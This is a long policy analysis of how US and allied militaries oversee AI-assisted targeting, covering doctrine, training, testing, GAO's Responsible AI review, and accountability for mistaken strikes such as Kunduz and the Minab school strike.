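An operator whose robot encounters an unclear figure in a window may have a few extra seconds to look. Doctrine, the military's written guidance on how to fight, can require the operator to use those seconds, and training can make this a habit. Testing shows how much to trust the software's label for the figure. The Pentagon is changing all three while it tries to field AI faster.

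### Current doctrine on AI advice

The public edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting manual dates from 2018, a year after Project Maven began. It allows commanders to set their own criteria for identifying targets. For example, a special operations commander could require a recent image and a second source before anyone treats a software label as an identification. But the manual doesn't specify what confidence score is high enough, whether a program's agreement with an analyst counts as a second source, or who must tell the commander that a model has changed.

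The unreleased revision of April 2026 may answer some of these questions. The passages that reached the press come from its chapter on future systems, in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), a manual on how to write doctrine, introduced "futures" chapters in November 2025, so those passages are probably more forecast than instruction. The manual also created a 300-day process for revising a publication and a 100-day one for changing it. Even 100 days is long compared with the week or two that companies in the Air Force's DASH trials took to build planning tools.

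The U.S. Air Force has updated its targeting doctrine to match the joint revision. According to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the new text includes 50 revised definitions and recent changes to dynamic targeting, and adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. These requirements are a little surprising because the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian harm program in 2025. They will help only if commands still have people to carry them out, and Central Command mostly lacked such staff at the time of the Minab strike.

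Special operations forces don't appear to have published any written rules of their own on AI advice. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a commander who called the difference between supporting and controlling the kill chain "the critical distinction". But software that only supports the kill chain can still determine which names a commander sees.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The lawmakers behind the provision are concerned about AI that generates target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the provision would be a "big change". If it survives negotiations over the final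 bill, the directive would cover recommendation software, which it now mostly leaves out.

### Draft procedures from Australia

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes what a gap in doctrine could mean for one officer. An Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike from a model supplied by an ally, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence team whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the evidence. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, then improvises a procedure. The strike goes well, which the author attributes to luck.

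Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to a set of values and "proportionate controls", but it doesn't specify what this commander should do. The author writes that, in practice, Australians deployed with allies follow whichever standard the ally built into the targeting tool. Special operations forces often depend on partners for tools and names, so they would face this problem frequently.

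The article proposes five procedures that units could adapt and try out in exercises.

| Procedure | What people would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and any warning about the data. The commander acknowledges each item | People can recite a score without knowing how often it is right |
| Bias flag | Staff mark a target if the training data is of unknown origin or came from a partner, or if the model has recently changed | The flag adds paperwork and a later review but doesn't stop the strike |
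| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve riskier strikes, or those a partner's system recommended | Both officers may rely on the same record |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer runs through five questions, and the commander acknowledges them | In 30 seconds, each question gets six |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, the score and the evidence, and a higher headquarters compares the records | It comes after the strike |

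The legal script is the most useful of the five for teaching doubt. Its first question is whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target, which a commander can't answer by repeating the AI's score. Its last question is what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds. If the officer has a good question, the commander should probably allow time for it.

The call-and-response could easily become a ritual, though the commander would at least learn from it when the model had changed. The article reminds readers that they "can say no", but none of the five procedures covers what happens after a refusal. A unit could default to not striking if an important question is still open when time runs out. Commanders would reasonably want an exception for when troops are under fire.

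The author also wants the Australian military to publish a matrix of standards, arranged by five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI. The article doesn't fill in any of the 45 combinations. Filling them in would be the hard part, but commanders could use even an empty matrix to see which situations nobody had thought about.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot missile system is the standard example of what happens when crews learn to run an automatic system but not to question it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries from conventional air defense units shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on April 2, killing its pilot.

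The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was diving at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes, including a fault in the aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly. It also found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

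In the Hornet's case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby after the first accident so that the system couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them, without realizing that this would release a weapon. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched.

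The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the board counted 41,000 coalition flights and up to 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery could have seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken attacks. With errors that rare, most crews could have learned to recognize one only in training.

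The Navy's Aegis system also detects, tracks and can automatically fire at incoming threats, but Scharre found that its crews used the automation differently. Before a mission, they write "doctrine statements", rules about which kinds of track the system may engage and how much a person must do first. The captain approves these rules, and the crew test them beforehand. The rules might allow automatic fire against a fast missile skimming the sea but require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft. The crew therefore have to think in advance about what the system will do.

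The comparison between Aegis and Patriot is imperfect, because ships often operate under emptier skies than those over Iraq and a captain usually has far more experience than a Patriot crew. Aegis also did not prevent disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The US Navy's investigation found that the system accurately showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. Under stress, the crew misread and misreported the data and took the plane for an attacking fighter. Crews therefore need practice in reading a display correctly under pressure as well as in questioning it.

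Before a mission, the commander of a special operations unit could write rules for which labels must go to an analyst and what the software must do if it loses track of a vehicle, and the unit could then rehearse both. The unit would also need to know its weapons' settings thoroughly. Just Security reports that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous. With such a weapon, a misunderstood order could have the same result as at the Patriot battery.

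### What special operators learn

In *Special operators need to be ‘lethal but also technically fluent,’ commander says*, Schogol (2026) reports from the May conference in Tampa that Admiral Bradley wants special operators to be "both lethal but also technically fluent". Bradley said that operators now need to understand how networks are built in order to communicate, and to evade many kinds of sensor in order to move. He also wants them to have the technical education to master the electromagnetic spectrum, which radios, radars and jammers use.

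Most of this is about operating equipment and surviving against an enemy who has it too. It helps with human control indirectly, since a team that can keep its radio link working can still call off a strike. But understanding a network doesn't tell someone how often a classifier mistakes a farmer for a gunman. Bradley also said that humans are more important than hardware and software, and Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, SOCOM's top enlisted leader, told the audience to be wary of anyone selling technology to replace the operator. Skepticism about sales pitches is healthy, but it doesn't teach anyone to check a system's recommendation.

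The Pentagon is also creating specialist careers. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced new frameworks for job specialties in each military department to build "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A later memo set December 4 as the deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. The frameworks cover the whole military, and their effect on special operations units isn't yet public.

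Specialists should become good at running the systems, and they may also learn when to doubt them, because a person who works with one drone for years will see it fail in many ways. But a career field doesn't guarantee that they will learn this, since the Patriot crew also had a specialty. Whether they do depends on whether instructors include false alarms, bad data and misleading labels in the exercises, and mark students down for trusting a wrong answer.

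The people who approve targets need this training as much as those who fly drones. The Joint Targeting School's August syllabus, *Joint Targeting Staff Course* (2026), lets instructors adapt the training to students' needs but doesn't override governing directives. Instructors could therefore teach students to question a confidence score, but they couldn't set the score at which a commander must ask for more evidence.

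Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown center, says service members must understand AI systems' limits and recognize when they shouldn't leave a decision to a machine, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). To teach this, somebody must first find out the limits, and the Pentagon must know whom to teach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that need AI skills. GAO's recommendations on this were still open in October 2026.

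### Testing before use and monitoring afterward

Militaries test a new system in two main stages. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether it meets its specifications, for example by running a classifier on images whose contents they already know. In *operational testing*, typical users try the system under realistic conditions, with bad weather, jamming and too little sleep. Operational testing matters more for human control because it can show whether the person and the software together catch mistakes. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time may do well in developmental testing even if its users approve nearly all of its errors.

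Passing tests in one place doesn't show that a program will work in another. Maven models worked in Afghanistan but failed in the Philippines. Monitoring after deployment is supposed to catch such failures. Suppose tests found that 10 percent of a program's alarms were wrong, and a unit in a new country then checks 50 alarms and finds ten wrong. If the true rate were still 10 percent, ten or more wrong alarms would occur in only about one in 40 such checks, so the unit would have good reason to distrust the program there.

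But somebody has to find out which of the 50 alarms were wrong. That is fairly easy for trucks that a patrol later inspects, but much harder for a man killed in a strike, since his file may never be reopened. If analysts count everyone the unit struck as correctly identified, the measured accuracy will be high however many identifications were wrong. Units should therefore also check alarms that never led to a strike, where they can still compare the software's label with what people on the ground learn later.

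A change to the model can also make old test results unreliable. The Cove proposes a new legal review of recommendation software whenever its model is updated, retrained or replaced. The article's example is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which showed that a military can lose its model for reasons unrelated to performance. A full legal review of every small update would be impractical. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases would take much less work and would show which updates need more attention.

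The Pentagon has fewer people to do independent testing than it had two years ago. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo also ended contractor support within seven days. In the memo, he predicted that the changes would save $300 million a year and make the force more lethal and efficient. Staffing partly recovered after a government-wide pause in layoffs that November.

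Staff who assess weapons told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, or programs in fields they didn't know well. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), they thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying so, but a much smaller staff with less expertise would probably find fewer problems.

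CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends putting data and evaluation teams in the combatant commands, which would include SOCOM. It also recommends that the Pentagon collect lessons from the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. An evaluation team inside a command could notice within days that a model was failing in a new country, but it couldn't replace an independent tester because it would work for the commander who wants to use the tool. Bradley has said that SOCOM tests its AI tools before deploying them, but the command doesn't appear to have published any results.

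### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO published the best public evidence on these practices on October 14, 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists SOCOM among them. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO compared them with six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 department memo, including oversight, verification and monitoring. The tenets aren't binding rules. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as something the department has signaled people should implement.

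| What GAO found | Figure |
|---|---|
| Projects with no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Officials who expected continuous monitoring | 7 of 10 |
| Projects whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the office that promotes Responsible AI | 3 of 10 |
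| Unfinished tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI | 29 of 64 |

The first finding is probably the most serious, because contractors build to the requirements and testers check against them. If the requirements don't include a display that shows the age of the evidence, a program can pass every test without one. The four projects that had identified no operational risks may have been safe, or their teams may not have looked carefully enough. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams could still fix these gaps.

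EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and that GAO warned against applying its results to the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The survey totals don't show how SOCOM's own project did. Each part of the Pentagon answered for itself, so any bias probably made the results look better than they were.

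The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four of the ten organizations said its help would have been useful during that time. The Marine Corps reported that tools for Responsible AI weren't available on classified networks. That would be a particular problem for special operations forces, which do much of their work on them. The Air Force complained that it got too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

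The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganized. GAO told NPR that nothing had changed by October 22.

The survey came before the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, so it can't show the strategy's effects. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. It also redefines Responsible AI as using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon had always presented Responsible AI partly as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops would use software they had reason to trust. The new strategy puts much more weight on speed and on removing limits. In January 2026, Hegseth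 also said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

*The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, describes AI moving from analytical support to an active role in planning and managing combat. That makes the old theory more important, because troops who can't check a plan in detail must rely on others to have tested the software that produced it.

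### The new autonomous warfare organizations

SOCOM has been closely involved in the Pentagon's drone plans. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began under SOCOM, and Conley's Air Force component was developing long-range attack drones with it. On July 1, 2026, Hegseth put the military's drone programs under a new manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary of defense and took over supervision of the group. In October SOCOM absorbed the group into a task force, apparently Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare. National Law Review calls that task force the organization to watch for operational testing, training and deployment.

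Hegseth then announced a much larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. It is planned to start operating by October 1, 2027. Owen West, a former Marine, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the interim effort preparing the command. Strasiser previously led work on unmanned systems at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, an elite SEAL unit, so special operations experience will probably influence the new command.

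The Autonomous Warfare Command's published mission doesn't mention human judgment. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission from a November 30 memo. The command is to work with industry "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) lists the main points of the September memo that founded the project. They cover staff, budgets, buying authority, careers and faster learning, but not human judgment.

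Directive 3000.09 will still apply to the command's weapons, and militaries don't usually put safety rules in mission statements. But organizations tend to measure progress toward the goals they are given. The command will be able to count how many drones it has fielded and what they cost, while no public instruction requires it to count how often operators catch a wrong target.

Hegseth also wants to use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous systems and decide which to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Ukraine's experience with jamming shows how much tests on a peacetime range can miss. But it is hard to measure how often people are misidentified in combat, because units often can't establish afterward who was in a building they struck.

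The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would authorize a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That could speed up testing and bring it closer to the people who use the drones. But the command would also be testing the systems it is responsible for fielding, while the independent test office has fewer people to check the results.

The memo plans for talks with Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and for a nominee to lead it by January 7, 2027, though Hegseth may delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation. The nominee will need Senate confirmation, so senators can ask what the command will test besides the drones' speed, range and cost.

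## Who answers when a strike goes wrong

Some strikes will hit the wrong target, however well a command tests its software and trains its people. Somebody then has to find out why and decide who should answer for it. Answering can mean prison, a reprimand, compensation or a public admission, and different rules govern each. Suppose the missile hit the gray pickup labeled "weapons transport, 91 percent", and the truck was carrying a family and its furniture.

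### Five routes to responsibility

An honest mistake isn't always unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. That wording comes from Additional Protocol I, which the United States hasn't joined, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include the danger to the attacker's own troops. To prove a breach, an investigator has to name an available check that the attacker skipped. For the pickup, that could be opening the truck's track, which would have shown the 40-minute gap.

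Tribunals judge an attacker on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he believed Soviet troops were close behind. They weren't, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified the destruction. A high-confidence label from a machine may make a false belief look reasonable in the same way. But software also makes more checks feasible. If a program can compare a target with public maps in two seconds, an attacker will find it hard to excuse skipping the comparison. It is less clear whether an attacker who chose the deadline can plead lack of time.

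Failing to take precautions breaches the law but usually isn't a crime in itself. To prove a war crime, prosecutors generally must also show a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The officer who authorized the strike on the pickup would have a good defense if he sincerely believed the label and had no reason to doubt it.

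Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if prosecutors show that the superior had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know what they were doing, and failed to prevent or punish it. The Australian article in *The Cove* on AI-assisted strikes treats this doctrine as the legal basis for accountability, and describes commanders who answer for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". But the doctrine fits that situation poorly, because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An analyst who honestly accepted the software's error probably hasn't committed one either, so there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. A commander who personally ordered the strike answers for the order itself, which is a different charge.

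Military discipline has a lower bar. Under US military law, people can be convicted of dereliction for failing, even through negligence, to perform a duty they knew or should have known they had. A reprimand requires even less. When AI is involved, the duty can be hard to identify. Vague doctrine on AI advice therefore protects people who follow that advice, because it's hard to punish an analyst for accepting a label without opening the truck's track if no rule requires opening it.

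State responsibility is the simplest kind to establish and one of the hardest to enforce. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. A family's government therefore needs to show only that US forces carried out the strike and that the strike broke an international rule, without identifying the guilty officer or explaining the software. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to the court after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

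Some of those families had also sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit because American law bars most claims that arise from combat. Military suppliers have a second defense if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A program that learns from data may weaken this defense, since nobody wrote its behavior into a specification for the government to approve. The family in the pickup would first have to overcome the bar on combat claims and then prove that a software defect caused the strike, using records that the government and the company hold.

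### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines may behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators can predict, so nobody can fairly take the blame. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He reasoned that the programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the particular target, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

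Militaries usually reply that a commander is always responsible, even for an unpredictable weapon, because the commander chose to use it. On this view, an officer who can't foresee roughly what a weapon will do shouldn't release it. Bradley's argument that people, unlike machines, can be held accountable reflects the same position.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by responsibility. An officer can owe an explanation, and lose a command, without much personal fault. The captain of the US destroyer Fitzgerald was asleep in his cabin when it collided with a container ship in 2017, killing seven sailors. The Navy removed him from command, and prosecutors brought criminal charges that the Navy later dropped. A military is free to adopt a rule that commanders must explain errors involving AI and can lose their commands over them, but it can't use that rule to imprison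 someone for a mistake that person couldn't have foreseen.

Sparrow's argument is about weapons that choose their own targets. With recommendation software, a person approves the target, so there is always someone to question. More often, the problem is that responsibility is spread across too many people. For example, an engineer sets the threshold, an agency supplies old data, an analyst accepts the label, a lawyer relies on the analyst, and the commander relies on the lawyer. Each may have a fair excuse, so a family can be killed with nobody at fault. This happened long before AI, but software adds people to the chain who have never heard of the target.

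An investigation may instead blame whoever pressed "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame and so protect the system and its makers. In the pickup case, an investigator could more easily fault the team leader, who had 30 seconds to confirm the truck, than whoever decided that the screen needn't show gaps in tracking. A promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees that there is an operator to blame, which helps everyone else who might be held responsible.

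### Kunduz, October 2015

Special operations forces had trouble assigning blame even when people made every decision. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship from US Air Force Special Operations Command fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The organization had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the building was on the no-strike list.

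That November, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described what had happened. American Special Forces were supporting Afghan troops, who wanted a strike on a government intelligence building that the Taliban had taken. The gunship had left early for what its crew thought was an emergency, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. Its data link then failed, so it couldn't send video or receive updates. The crew moved farther away because of a possible missile threat, and the target's coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital. The American ground commander, who could see neither building, authorized the attack.

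About a minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram. Headquarters had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched those of the Kunduz hospital. Software could have made that comparison instantly, so the strike is a good argument for automating some checks rather than leaving targets to human judgment alone.

US Central Command published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this wasn't a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands, counseling or removal from command, and nobody faced a court-martial. The military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

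Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place. The military's conclusion was consistent with its view of the law, under which a war crime requires intent but a breach of the rule on precautions does not. A reader can accept every fact in the investigation and still reject its result, because the dispute is partly about whether gross carelessness should be a crime. The military did at least discipline people outside the crew, so the last people in the chain didn't take all the blame.

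### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

Unlike the crew at Kunduz, who had bad information, the commander in the first of the US strikes on alleged drug boats apparently had a clear picture and plenty of time. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed in Caribbean*, drawing on Reuters, describes a classified video shown to lawmakers. A munition burst above a boat carrying 11 people and left two men alive, shirtless and without weapons or radios. The video shows them trying for about an hour to turn over the broken bow, without success. Three more munitions then hit the wreckage and killed them.

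Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the most secretive American units, ordered those further strikes. He judged that cocaine was keeping the wreck afloat and that someone might recover it. There was some doubt at first about who had given the order. Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike*, an Associated Press report, says the administration named Bradley, while one source thought it unclear whether Defense Secretary Hegseth was involved. Hegseth said he had seen no survivors and hadn't stayed to watch the rest of the mission, and he attributed the second strike to the "fog of war".

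Officials and their supporters have given three justifications, and each depends on different facts.

| Justification | Who gave it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The strike was needed to sink the boat | The AP's sources; Bradley's reasoning was similar | The wreck was a lawful target, and its destruction justified killing two people who might have been rescued first |
| The strike was self-defense | The White House | The wreck or the men posed a threat |
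| The men may still have been in the fight | The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress | The men were carrying on hostilities, not just trying to stay alive |

The first two appear in Castanet's account and in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026), and the third in CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*. The third looks weak on the facts described, since anyone who didn't want to drown would have tried to right the boat. Senator Tom Cotton, who saw the video, disagreed and thought the men were trying to save their cargo and "stay in the fight". The Law of War Manual forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting and treats an order to attack them as clearly illegal. Some legal scholars add that the second strike would have been unlawful whether or not the United States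 was in an armed conflict with the cartels, which is in dispute.

There is no public evidence that AI influenced the second strike. By the four-part test, Bradley seems to have had information, time, authority to refuse and the means to stop. The strike would have met his later promise to keep a human in the loop. But the test measures only whether a person controlled the attack, and a person in full control can still order an unlawful one.

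Human control did not produce agreement about who was responsible, either. Representative Jim Himes called the video one of the most troubling things he had ever seen, while Cotton thought Bradley and Hegseth had acted properly. In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that lawmakers were demanding release of the unedited video. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the boat strikes followed the six-phase targeting cycle but has excluded the question of their legality, even though a strike that followed all six phases could still be a crime.

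### The investigation of Minab

There is more evidence that the US strike on the school in Minab, Iran, was a mistake, but officials have explained even less about it. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In March Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

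The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. In May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. But in July President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Cohen found that Central Command had also left out a standard step. The military assesses battle damage after a strike in up to three stages. The first two were finished within a week and pointed to the United States. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source blamed "damage control", because a similar assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's account of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director had then lost his job. A US official said instead that the outside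 investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time.

Even if the official is right, the command's decision to restrict access to the results had a drawback. Only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, possibly from equally old records.

Congress has tried to make the Pentagon hand over the report. The Straits Times reports that the House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to do so within 30 days of completion, and that the Senate's draft has similar language. The House wording is weak because the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon considers the investigation ongoing, as it still did in October, although officials told reporters that it had been all but complete for months. Subpoenas may work better, and the new Democratic committee chairs will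 be able to issue them from January.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats also asked whether the Maven software had identified the school and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. No public answer has settled those questions. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes a further letter in September, which raised the possibility that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance and that this had led to faulty operations.

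Palantir's denial of responsibility for Maven's data has some support. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users of such tools often develop working understandings that differ from the contract, as some staff apparently did when they relied on Maven to flag stale records. Palantir employs former senior officers at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If any of them knew about the mistaken expectation and said nothing, the company's denial would be harder to defend. No published evidence shows that they did.

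### The UN mission's finding

On September 17, 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure went beyond negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile.

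"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The mission also attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. The senior commanders who reportedly approved strikes despite warnings about old records are the obvious people to investigate, but only the unreleased report is likely to show who saw what.

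The mission and US officials also describe the intelligence differently. The mission says the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while US officials have described an outdated label in a database. Both could be true, since a report about a commander would have seemed to confirm the label. If so, staff also failed to verify a second source.

The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense", and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as reported, disputed any specific fact about the school. The mission's report isn't legally binding, though prosecutors may be able to use its evidence. A case at the International Criminal Court looks unlikely because neither Iran nor the United States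 has joined the court.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't write legislation, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington the day before. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a software supplier, so the hearing could define the problem but couldn't establish what happened at Minab.

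### Fewer people to investigate

Civilian-harm staff work both before and after a strike. Their work beforehand includes checking that targets are military and suggesting smaller weapons, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The Pentagon's 2022 plan also assigned staff to assess reports of civilian deaths, including those from outside groups, and to keep the results where other commands could learn from them.

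By the time of the strike on Minab, cuts of roughly 90 percent had left these teams with fewer than 20 people, only one of them at Central Command. Suppose that only 1 percent of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran led to a credible report of civilian harm. One person spending two days on each of those 130 cases would need 260 working days, or about a year. Some commands paid for analysts out of their own budgets, so actual capacity may be a little higher. A major incident like Minab will still bring in a general and a formal investigation, but nobody may examine a strike that kills three people in a car, which is much more typical of special operations.

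The Pentagon's inspector general described civilian protection work as largely "inactive", according to Salon's *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote in July that cuts to this work may have broken federal law, since Congress had required a center for it in 2022. They also asked why the department hadn't cooperated with the inspector general. Monitoring groups had recorded a surge in reported civilian casualties in Somalia and Yemen as the staff shrank. The cuts also make official figures less useful, because a command that assesses fewer reports will confirm fewer deaths.

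### The record an investigator needs

When people pass information by radio or text, they often leave a record. After the Uruzgan strike in 2010, investigators could compare what the screeners had typed with what the pilot told the ground team. Software can omit a fact without recording the omission, so its users have to decide in advance what to save.

| Record | What an investigator could establish |
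|---|---|
| The data behind the target, with the date and source of each item | Whether the evidence was old, and whether several reports came from one source |
| The software version, model and settings | Whether the tool behaved as its testers expected |
| The recommendation as it appeared, with its score, rank and warnings | What the machine contributed |
| What each reviewer opened | Whether anybody looked beyond the summary |
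| When each reviewer received the target and decided | Whether the reviewer had time to check |
| Questions, objections and refusals, and what followed | Whether a doubt reached the person who approved the strike |
| The named approver, the authority that person relied on and the legal advice | Who made the decision, and on what grounds |

Rerunning the software after a strike may not reproduce what its operators saw. Palantir has changed Maven since Minab, so an investigator who loaded the old data into the current version might see a warning that nobody saw in February. Programs built on language models can also answer the same question differently each time. The command therefore has to save the original output.

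The after-action record that The Cove proposes would be a good start, but its description doesn't include how long the decision took or whether anyone objected. Without those details, an investigator could reconstruct the recommendation and still not know whether the commander had a real chance to refuse it.

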